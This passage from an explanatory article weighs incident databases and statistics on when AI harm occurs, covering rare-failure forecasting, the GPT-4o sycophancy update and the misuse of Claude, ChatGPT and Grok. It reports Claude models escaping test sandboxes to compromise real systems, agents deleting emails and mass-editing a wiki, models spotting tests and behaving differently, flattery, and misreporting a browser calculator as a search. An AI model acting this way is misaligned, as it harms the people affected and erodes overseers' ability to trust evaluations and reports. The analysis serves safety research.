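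Four other entries are debatable. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* concerns an agent that Meta built for its own staff. It gave bad technical advice on an internal forum, and employees gained access to data they had no permission to see. The tool had no public release ahead of it, so the rule's second condition is hard to apply. Another entry alleges bias in Meta's AI-assisted layoffs, but its title does not name the maker of the software. The last two involve a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into oncoming traffic and a US Navy drone boat that capsized a support vessel, and either system might still have been in testing. Counting all four would bring the total to six, or 4 per cent.

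By contrast, an OpenClaw agent's attempt to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, does not count as a laboratory incident. Yue worked at an AI developer but was using a publicly available tool like any other customer.

On any reasonable version of the rule, at least 95 per cent of these entries began after deployment or had nothing to do with a developer's internal work. That agrees well with the automatic labels for the larger set. It is weaker support for the narrower claim that harm comes from the public release of frontier models. Only 22 of the 148 titles mention ChatGPT, GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude or Copilot, and one of those is the Mythos test. In many scams, nobody knows which tool the criminals used. Much of the rest concerns different technology. Eleven of the 18 entries on physical systems are about robotaxis, and police forces buy facial recognition that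 its makers never offer to the public. Simon Mylius, a researcher on the MIT tracker, complains in TIME that grouping such different systems together makes trends very hard to see.

The count also goes by when something went wrong, which can be long after its cause. One entry concerns a Californian man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before a suicide attempt in March 2025. The incident counts as happening after release because he was a member of the public using a public product. But, as with the sycophantic update, OpenAI could shape and test the model's responses before release, so the entries on chatbots can't show whether governments should inspect the training, the tests or the finished product.

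### How editors shape the list

Atherton warns against treating the size of a group as a measure of how often that kind of harm occurs. For example, 14 of the 25 political entries come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because reports of fake media around its election led Atherton to read the local press and look for earlier cases. Fake political videos may be no more common there than in dozens of countries whose newspapers nobody at the database has searched.

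The three-month period is also misleading. Only 56 of the 148 entries have an incident date between May and July 2026. Most of the others are older, some from as early as 2020, because editors were catching up on earlier reports. Several agent incidents became public too late in July for this list, so Atherton held them for the next one. Because the list has only two pre-release cases, a cut-off a few weeks later could have raised that number noticeably.

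A patient search of the local press finds cases that international news would miss, and these limits don't mean the database was compiled carelessly. But the percentages describe a collection that a few people built with limited time, so it would be misleading to quote 1.4 per cent as though it came from a random sample.

### Events that stay inside companies

Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies, which is a more serious problem for determining when harm happens. If an unreleased model misbehaves during a test, perhaps only a few employees will know, and their employer usually decides whether to tell anyone.

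The known cases show how much public disclosure depends on luck or on the company's choice. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause five days later, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026). Meta confirmed the trouble with its internal agent after The Information obtained internal messages and an incident report, but said nobody had mishandled user data. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the Mythos posting on 7 April, but the event drew little attention amid news about the model's abilities, and the AI Incident Database had no entry for it until 30 July.

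In another event, starting in mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki about programming and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the company's explanation for not disclosing it earlier, which was that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. Leaving out similar events makes an incident count too low, though it may be a sensible way to decide what the public needs to hear. For example, a laboratory that reported its first needlestick injury and left out the next nine because they were similar would look ten times safer than it was.

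AI companies sometimes don't know about incidents involving their own models. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had reached the internet and compromised real systems. The earliest happened in April, about three months before Anthropic announced them. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Without the review, these incidents might never have been recorded.

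Unlike the two incident collections, Anthropic's search also counted the total number of runs, which gives a rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers only tests of hacking ability, many of them in environments that an outside partner had set up wrongly, so it doesn't apply to ordinary use. Other developers could calculate the same rate for their own tests. Nobody has a comparable figure for harms per million conversations in public use of AI.

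Harms after release also go unrecorded. Atherton told TIME that all the reporting in the world is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms." Someone who loses money to a voice-cloning scam may be too embarrassed to tell anybody, and a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used. New laws in California and the European Union require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

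Laboratory accidents give a rough idea of how much under-reporting can distort a total. The wider search by Dhawan and colleagues found 2.3 times as many infections as the earlier review. Under-reporting before deployment would have to be far greater to explain the difference in the AI records. The labelled entries contain 958 post-deployment events and 22 pre-deployment ones, so even if the database had captured every harm after deployment, the true number before deployment would have to be about 44 times the recorded number for the two totals to be equal.

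Under-reporting on that scale is possible, because a secret test leaves fewer traces than a sick laboratory worker. But it seems unlikely, because many post-release harms must also be missing from the records. Measured by number of events, most AI harm so far has probably followed deployment.

### One entry for a flyer, one for a bombed school

The number of incidents is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because each entry counts once however severe it is. In one of the 148 entries, the city of Spokane gave out an AI-generated flyer that resembled a local designer's artwork. Another concerns a deadly US strike on a primary school in Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. A later entry concerns a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

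The MIT tracker tries to weight each event by its severity, using ratings for ten types of harm, but people disagree about the ratings. In the MIT team's test, the two human reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes any exact figure for the share of *harm* that follows deployment hard to defend. It is clearer that the most serious harm tends to follow deployment, since the deaths among the 148 entries all involve systems already in use, while the two clear pre-release cases are a break-in and a leak of technical details.

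Even if incident records measured severity perfectly, they wouldn't include disasters that haven't happened yet. Records of widely used chatbots go back only about four years, which is too short for the absence of a rare catastrophe to mean much. This is true whether the catastrophe would start in a company's own computers or with a member of the public, so the absence of one so far doesn't show that either source is safer.

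Such a total can change abruptly, as it did in the pathogen record. In 2018, an analyst could have counted every escape to date correctly and still not foreseen that an outbreak from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou the next year would account for nearly all the human cases.

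## How rare failures become common harms among millions of users

The expected harm from a released model depends on how often people use it, how often it fails and how much damage each failure does:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × severity

A formula like the one for laboratory accidents applies here, but with far more chances to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models answer billions of queries every day. A failure can therefore be so rare that most people never see it, yet still happen many times a day. If one conversation in a million produces a harmful answer, a service with a billion conversations a day will average 1,000 harmful answers a day.

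For the gravest harms, such as working instructions for a weapon, the chance of even one failure may matter more than the average. If each use has a chance p of failing, it has a chance 1 − p of going well. The chance that N independent uses all go well is (1 − p)^N, so:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent, even though the average is one failure per million uses, because some batches of a million contain several failures and others contain none. Over ten million uses, the chance rises above 99.99 per cent.

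### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations before release and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a short run of tests can easily miss a rare failure. To find out how high it could be, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and:

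p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n tests can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, but can't rule out lower ones.

If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would allow up to 30,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, as many conversations as the public would have in three days. Drug trials have the same problem, since they usually enrol a few thousand people at most.

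The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the testers recognise every failure. Developers often write or select difficult prompts to look for particular problems, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains. Such tests are good for finding known weaknesses, but they can miss problems nobody thought to look for, and their failure rates don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

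Models can also recognise tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real conversations, the model labelled almost all conversations from some standard coding tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a very long series of tests without a failure may be weak evidence of how it behaves with the public.

Most tests are also short, while some people talk to a chatbot for months. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers cannot foresee all the risks of these long relationships and need to monitor models after release. It cites a survey which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people and AI systems interact. Developers have since added tests of long conversations.

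Finally, a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. A program judged the answers, and wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 would inflate the second figure considerably. These models are also much weaker than current frontier models. Still, the experiment is good evidence that one safe answer doesn't mean the next will be safe.

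### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Running billions of tests is too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small samples. A query that doesn't produce a harmful answer can still have come close, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each query's probability of producing one. They then studied how the highest probability grew as they added queries.

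They converted each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest queries, this score tends to follow a straight line:

score of the riskiest query among n ≈ A + B × ln n

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Extending the line gives the riskiest of 100,000 queries about a 1 in 50 chance. A developer could make this prediction even if the original test produced no harmful answers.

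Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query came that close 72 per cent of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could release a dangerous model.

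A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, but it is much better than no forecast. The larger problem is how much these experiments differ from public use. The biggest simulated releases were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while a billion real queries would be a million times the size of a 1,000-query test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale, but checking would be too expensive. They also drew the test and "release" queries from the same source, so the experiments didn't cover people who change their approach after a refusal or find new uses for a model.

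Later research has made the individual probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as repeatedly asking the original model. But they found that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. *PosteriorBench* (2026) covers the related task of finding likely conversations in which a chosen rare behaviour occurs, so that developers can see what it looks like before release.

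OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders count the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after release, and OpenAI later compares the forecast with what happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes results from about 1.3 million conversations. Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and GPT-5.2 could barely distinguish the replayed conversations from real ones.

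The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which are the cases in which a developer most needs a warning.

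The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that threshold would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI therefore continues to use targeted tests for rare, severe failures, but somebody has to decide what those tests should look for.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Unlike rare failures, the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was common enough for users to notice within days, but none of OpenAI's checks measured it. OpenAI ran four main kinds of check on its updates at the time.

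| Check | What it covered | What happened with the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that it was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | They did not stop the launch |
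| A trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically covered sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. OpenAI had not told the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy either. It also gave faults such as deception and invented facts less weight than the risks covered by its main safety tests. It tracked these faults mostly to measure its progress, and they did not normally block a launch.

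A larger trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. The trial avoided many of the usual problems with tests because its participants were real users having real conversations. But it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often enjoy flattery. More participants would only have made that measurement more precise.

After the launch, users posted examples of extravagant praise. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a more worrying example, a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with slogans celebrating hunger. These cases show that the model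 could behave this way, but not how often it did, because nobody collected them as a random sample.

Late on the Sunday night after the launch, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. OpenAI then rolled back to the previous version, taking another day to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. It later concluded that no launch is really small. It also said it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery about a poem does little harm, but it could be dangerous to someone thinking of stopping their medication. The severity in the formula had therefore changed with how people used the product, even where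 the model's behaviour had stayed the same.

### People in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, and OpenAI's total had reached 1.2 billion by September 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
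|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The last column is only a projection. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported an audience of more than 900 million in February but did not update the shares.

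Even the original shares are uncertain, because small errors can greatly distort estimates of something rare. Suppose that 0.10 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of users. The reported share would be 0.15 per cent, and 400,000 of the 1.2 million people in the first row would have been flagged wrongly. The system could also miss people who hide their intentions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

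These are counts of people who may be in distress, and most of that distress probably has other causes. Platformer reported that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and that 12.6 per cent of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Those are yearly rates for one country, so they can't be compared directly with a weekly share of users worldwide. But any product with a billion users will have many who are suicidal, even if it doesn't affect anyone's mental health.

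To estimate the harm done by the model, two more quantities are necessary:

people harmed = people in distress × share who get a bad answer × share whom the answer makes worse

OpenAI has published an estimate only of the first. It says that updates to its models and safeguards cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by about 65 per cent, but not what the rate was before. If the earlier rate were a hypothetical 10 per cent, the new rate would be 3.5 per cent, or 42,000 of the 1.2 million people; if it were 0.1 per cent, the new rate would be 0.035 per cent, or 420 people. The number of bad answers therefore can't be worked out from the published improvement alone. An answer can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without hurting anyone, and the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

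OpenAI's new model gave satisfactory answers in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* says that the company built these tests around cases its existing models had handled poorly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless presented the remaining 9 per cent as the rate at which ChatGPT fails to direct people to help. Multiplying that 9 per cent by 1.2 million to get 108,000 people a week is invalid for the same reason.

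Chatbots can harm people who were already ill, and these people may be the most vulnerable. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users, including dangerous ones. Because the analysis looked at users with delusions, it is evidence that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens among all users. Chatbots may also comfort people or persuade them to seek help, which a count of bad answers would miss. The best way to separate a chatbot's effect on a whole population from what would have happened anyway is to compare similar people who use different versions. Courts now face a similar problem with individual users in lawsuits against OpenAI.

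### Small effects on many people

One recent experiment made such a comparison for political persuasion. Many people fear that an AI company could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour a policy or candidate. This might barely change each person's views, but could still decide an election if it reached millions of voters.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups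 had an ordinary chatbot, but the third group also had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), which could easily be chance. One open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). A more sensitive scale that combined three questions did show a small effect of covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

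Much of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations in the covert group, and 40 per cent of that group never saw a mention. This was even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service after only a third of the group saw a mention in the first five weeks. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. Passing remarks are probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

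Multiplying the effect of an open conversation by a chatbot's whole audience would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. Among a million voters, an effect of 21 percentage points would change 210,000 votes, while an effect of 1 point would change 10,000. Even 10,000 changed votes would shift the margin between the two sides by 20,000, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But the experiment always pushed people away from their existing view, whereas a real campaign would push everyone the same way and could not change the votes of people who already agreed.

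Covert persuasion may be even weaker in ordinary life than in this experiment, because the researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions and paid participants to use the service often. It could also be stronger, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be subtle. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it raise politics more often, though it would risk discovery. Even with the subtle instructions, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

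The result also doesn't carry over to every small effect. A chatbot can flatter someone in almost any conversation, but it can argue about basic income only when the conversation allows it. The GPT-4o fault could therefore affect people far more often than the covert arguments could, and people tend to like flattery. This experiment can't show whether the effect on each person was large enough to matter.

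### Faults that every user shares

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that each use fails independently. That is roughly true of most laboratory accidents, since a needlestick injury in one building doesn't make another more likely elsewhere. The assumption fits faults in an AI model poorly, because everyone who uses the model is exposed to the same fault.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into otherwise unconnected users' conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recall.

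Suppose 100 laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. On average there will be ten accidents a year, and in about three years out of four the total will be between 7 and 13. Now suppose 100 hospitals all rely on one AI model, which has a 10 per cent chance each year of developing a serious fault that affects them all. The average is still ten affected hospitals a year, but in nine years out of ten no hospital has a problem, and in the tenth all 100 do. A health service that could cope with ten failures every year might not cope with 100 at once, and it would learn very little about the risk from several years without a fault.

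A shared fault can also be easier to correct. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o for everyone with one rollback, whereas bad practice in 100 laboratories may have to be corrected separately in each one.

The contrast with laboratories is only partial. Laboratories can share suppliers, materials and mistaken procedures, and the salmonella outbreak across 38 US states was a single event. Also, a weakness in a model doesn't produce the same answer every time, and people who use another company's model may not encounter it at all. The danger is greatest when many people depend on the same version of one model for the same task.

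Developers can introduce a new shared fault whenever they change a model or its instructions, so tests that found no faults in the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

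## How misuse, integrations and agents add risk after release

A developer can test its own updates before people use them, but it has much less control over what others do with a model after release. Some users want to cause harm, integrators connect the model to data and audiences the developer never tested it with, and agents act on real accounts in situations nobody tested in advance.

### A tiny share of a billion users

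If one in 100,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users wanted help with a serious crime, that would be 12,000 people. Nobody knows the real share, but even one in a million would be 1,200. A laboratory that works with listed pathogens can give the FBI the name of everyone who needs clearance. AI companies accept almost anyone who signs up and learn what users intend, if at all, from what they type.

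Picking these people out is hard even with very accurate software. A program that flagged 99 per cent of the 12,000 and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everybody else would flag 11,880 would-be criminals and about 1.2 million other people, so roughly 99 of every 100 flagged users would be innocent. A company can't reasonably ban them all, so investigators have to look at whole accounts, and by then the misuse has usually started.

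Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for tasks such as writing malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from it how many Anthropic missed.

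Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable cases the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. Hackers that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government or the drone industry. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now sustain campaigns that needed many skilled people a year ago. This conclusion is partly a judgement, because the company could see what these people did with Claude but not what they would have managed without it.

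Engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the bans couldn't undo the help it had already received.

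AI's contribution to propaganda is harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, and published its findings as *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local employees seem to have written most of the centre's material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for, as Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

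The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The comments were the easiest part to produce in bulk but seem to have achieved the least, getting few likes, views or replies. The articles reached readers because editors accepted them. OpenAI says both campaigns closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

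OpenAI could ban the accounts once it found them. Editors could have stopped the Iranian articles earlier by checking that the journalists existed, a check that works just as well on articles written by people. A commercial service that used Claude to influence Malaysian politics ran about 1,000 fake accounts, but even with that many, Anthropic found no evidence that its material had spread to real communities.

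### Scientists who would probably pass a background check

Some of Anthropic's cases involve the same kind of research that the July 2026 policy on pathogens restricts. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Another group tried to get Claude's help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Chikungunya causes fever and severe joint pain. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The work could help with vaccines or early warning of a pandemic, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus.

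Vetting users in advance, as is done with laboratory staff, might not have made much difference here, because these were working scientists and the bird flu researcher belonged to a credible institution. Vetting also fails if someone else gets hold of an approved account. In one of the hacking cases, criminals used a victim's stolen access to an AI model for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

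Filters on particular requests did more. They kept the bird flu researcher off Anthropic's stronger models, and Anthropic judges that the weaker ones gave mainly clerical help. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, but the platform the scientists used switched to another company's model for work that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the platform's operator returned within days. One developer's safeguards therefore protect the public much less if a rival offers the same ability without them.

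The scientists' institutions and governments could have refused to let the experiments go ahead, which no AI company can do. If the danger lies in making a virus, laboratory oversight still applies no matter where the scientist got the advice. The US policy would have covered these projects only if they had US federal funding.

### What defenders gain from the same access

Wide access also helps people who protect computer systems. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

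The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but the number has risen. On these figures, attackers have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded the year before. Recording more flaws can also help defenders, because most of the flaws already existed and a software maker can repair only the ones it knows about. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on whether they repair flaws faster than attackers can use them, which these figures don't measure.

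Defenders can sometimes use a model to look for software flaws without a public release. The staged release of Gemini 4 Carbon let trusted defenders do this before attackers had the same model. But a short list of trusted users will leave out many small companies and volunteers whose software also needs checking.

### Grok's image editing on X

How much harm a malicious user can do depends partly on the product around the model. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, also owns the social network X. On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk encouraged X's users to try editing images and videos with Grok, according to Padilla's *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*. One click on a picture opened the editing tool, and X did not ask or notify the person pictured, according to Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'*. People could also send requests to Grok's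 account, which posted the results publicly.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. That is a fourteenfold rise, to about 20,000 images an hour.

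Estimates of how many of the images were sexual differ partly because they count different things. Conger and colleagues looked only for sexualised images of women. They used two AI models and some manual checks on a set of 525,000 images, and conservatively estimated a total of 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children. It found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and estimated a total of about 3 million over a slightly longer period. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 overall. Allowing for chance alone, the plausible range for this figure is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

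Neither estimate measures consent. The campaign group's definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, which could include users who had edited pictures of themselves. An automated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which the sample does not support. This uncertainty matters much less for the images of children, because children cannot consent.

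By 3 January a post from Grok's account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). X told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, TechSpot reported. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to certain paying customers, which considerably reduced the number of images. The following week it stopped accepting requests to that account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. It also promised to block such images where they are illegal, according to SpaceDaily. These limits on the account did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

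Regulators reacted within days but had few ways to stop the images while they were spreading. Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications regulator began investigating X users and said it would summon a company representative. In Brazil, the lawmaker Erika Hilton complained to federal prosecutors and wanted X's AI functions switched off during an investigation. California's attorney general and authorities in several other countries, including Britain, India and France, also opened inquiries. A new US law against spreading intimate images without consent was still months from taking effect.

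xAI was in the best position to prevent all this, since it was both developer and integrator. X knows which account posted a photograph, so it could have let people edit only their own pictures. It could also have launched with the rule on revealing clothes that it adopted three weeks later. Finding the problem would not have taken the billions of tests that rare failures require. If anything like two-thirds of requests in a trial had produced sexual images, a hundred edits would have been enough. A trial before Musk's post might have looked more innocent, though, because the post itself gave many people the idea.

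Software for making fake nudes was available long before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or connection to a large platform. Testing the image model alone would have missed all three, because they are features of the product.

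### How far safety depends on the model

An image model cannot determine from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed to an edit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most misuse is similar, because the model lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. A developer could rule out phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails, which would block a great deal of honest work. They conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, have to be placed where people use a model's output.

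They would also change the purpose of testing. On their view a test can't tell a developer whether criminals could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. It can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. To decide about a release, they want to know its marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm with the model available − harm without it

The second term includes harm that people would have done with search engines, older software or models already in public use. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that public weights added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk from fake intimate images. The later use of Grok to make such images fits their judgment, although Grok runs on xAI's own computers. AI now finds far more software flaws than it did in 2024, so their view of that risk needs revisiting.

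The argument has limits. Its authors apply it mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some content, including sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse to make it. They first put intimate images of adults in the same group, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the adult has consented. The model can avoid making abusive images only by refusing to make any intimate images of adults. Many developers accept that restriction because a model that won't produce nudes is still useful for almost everything else.

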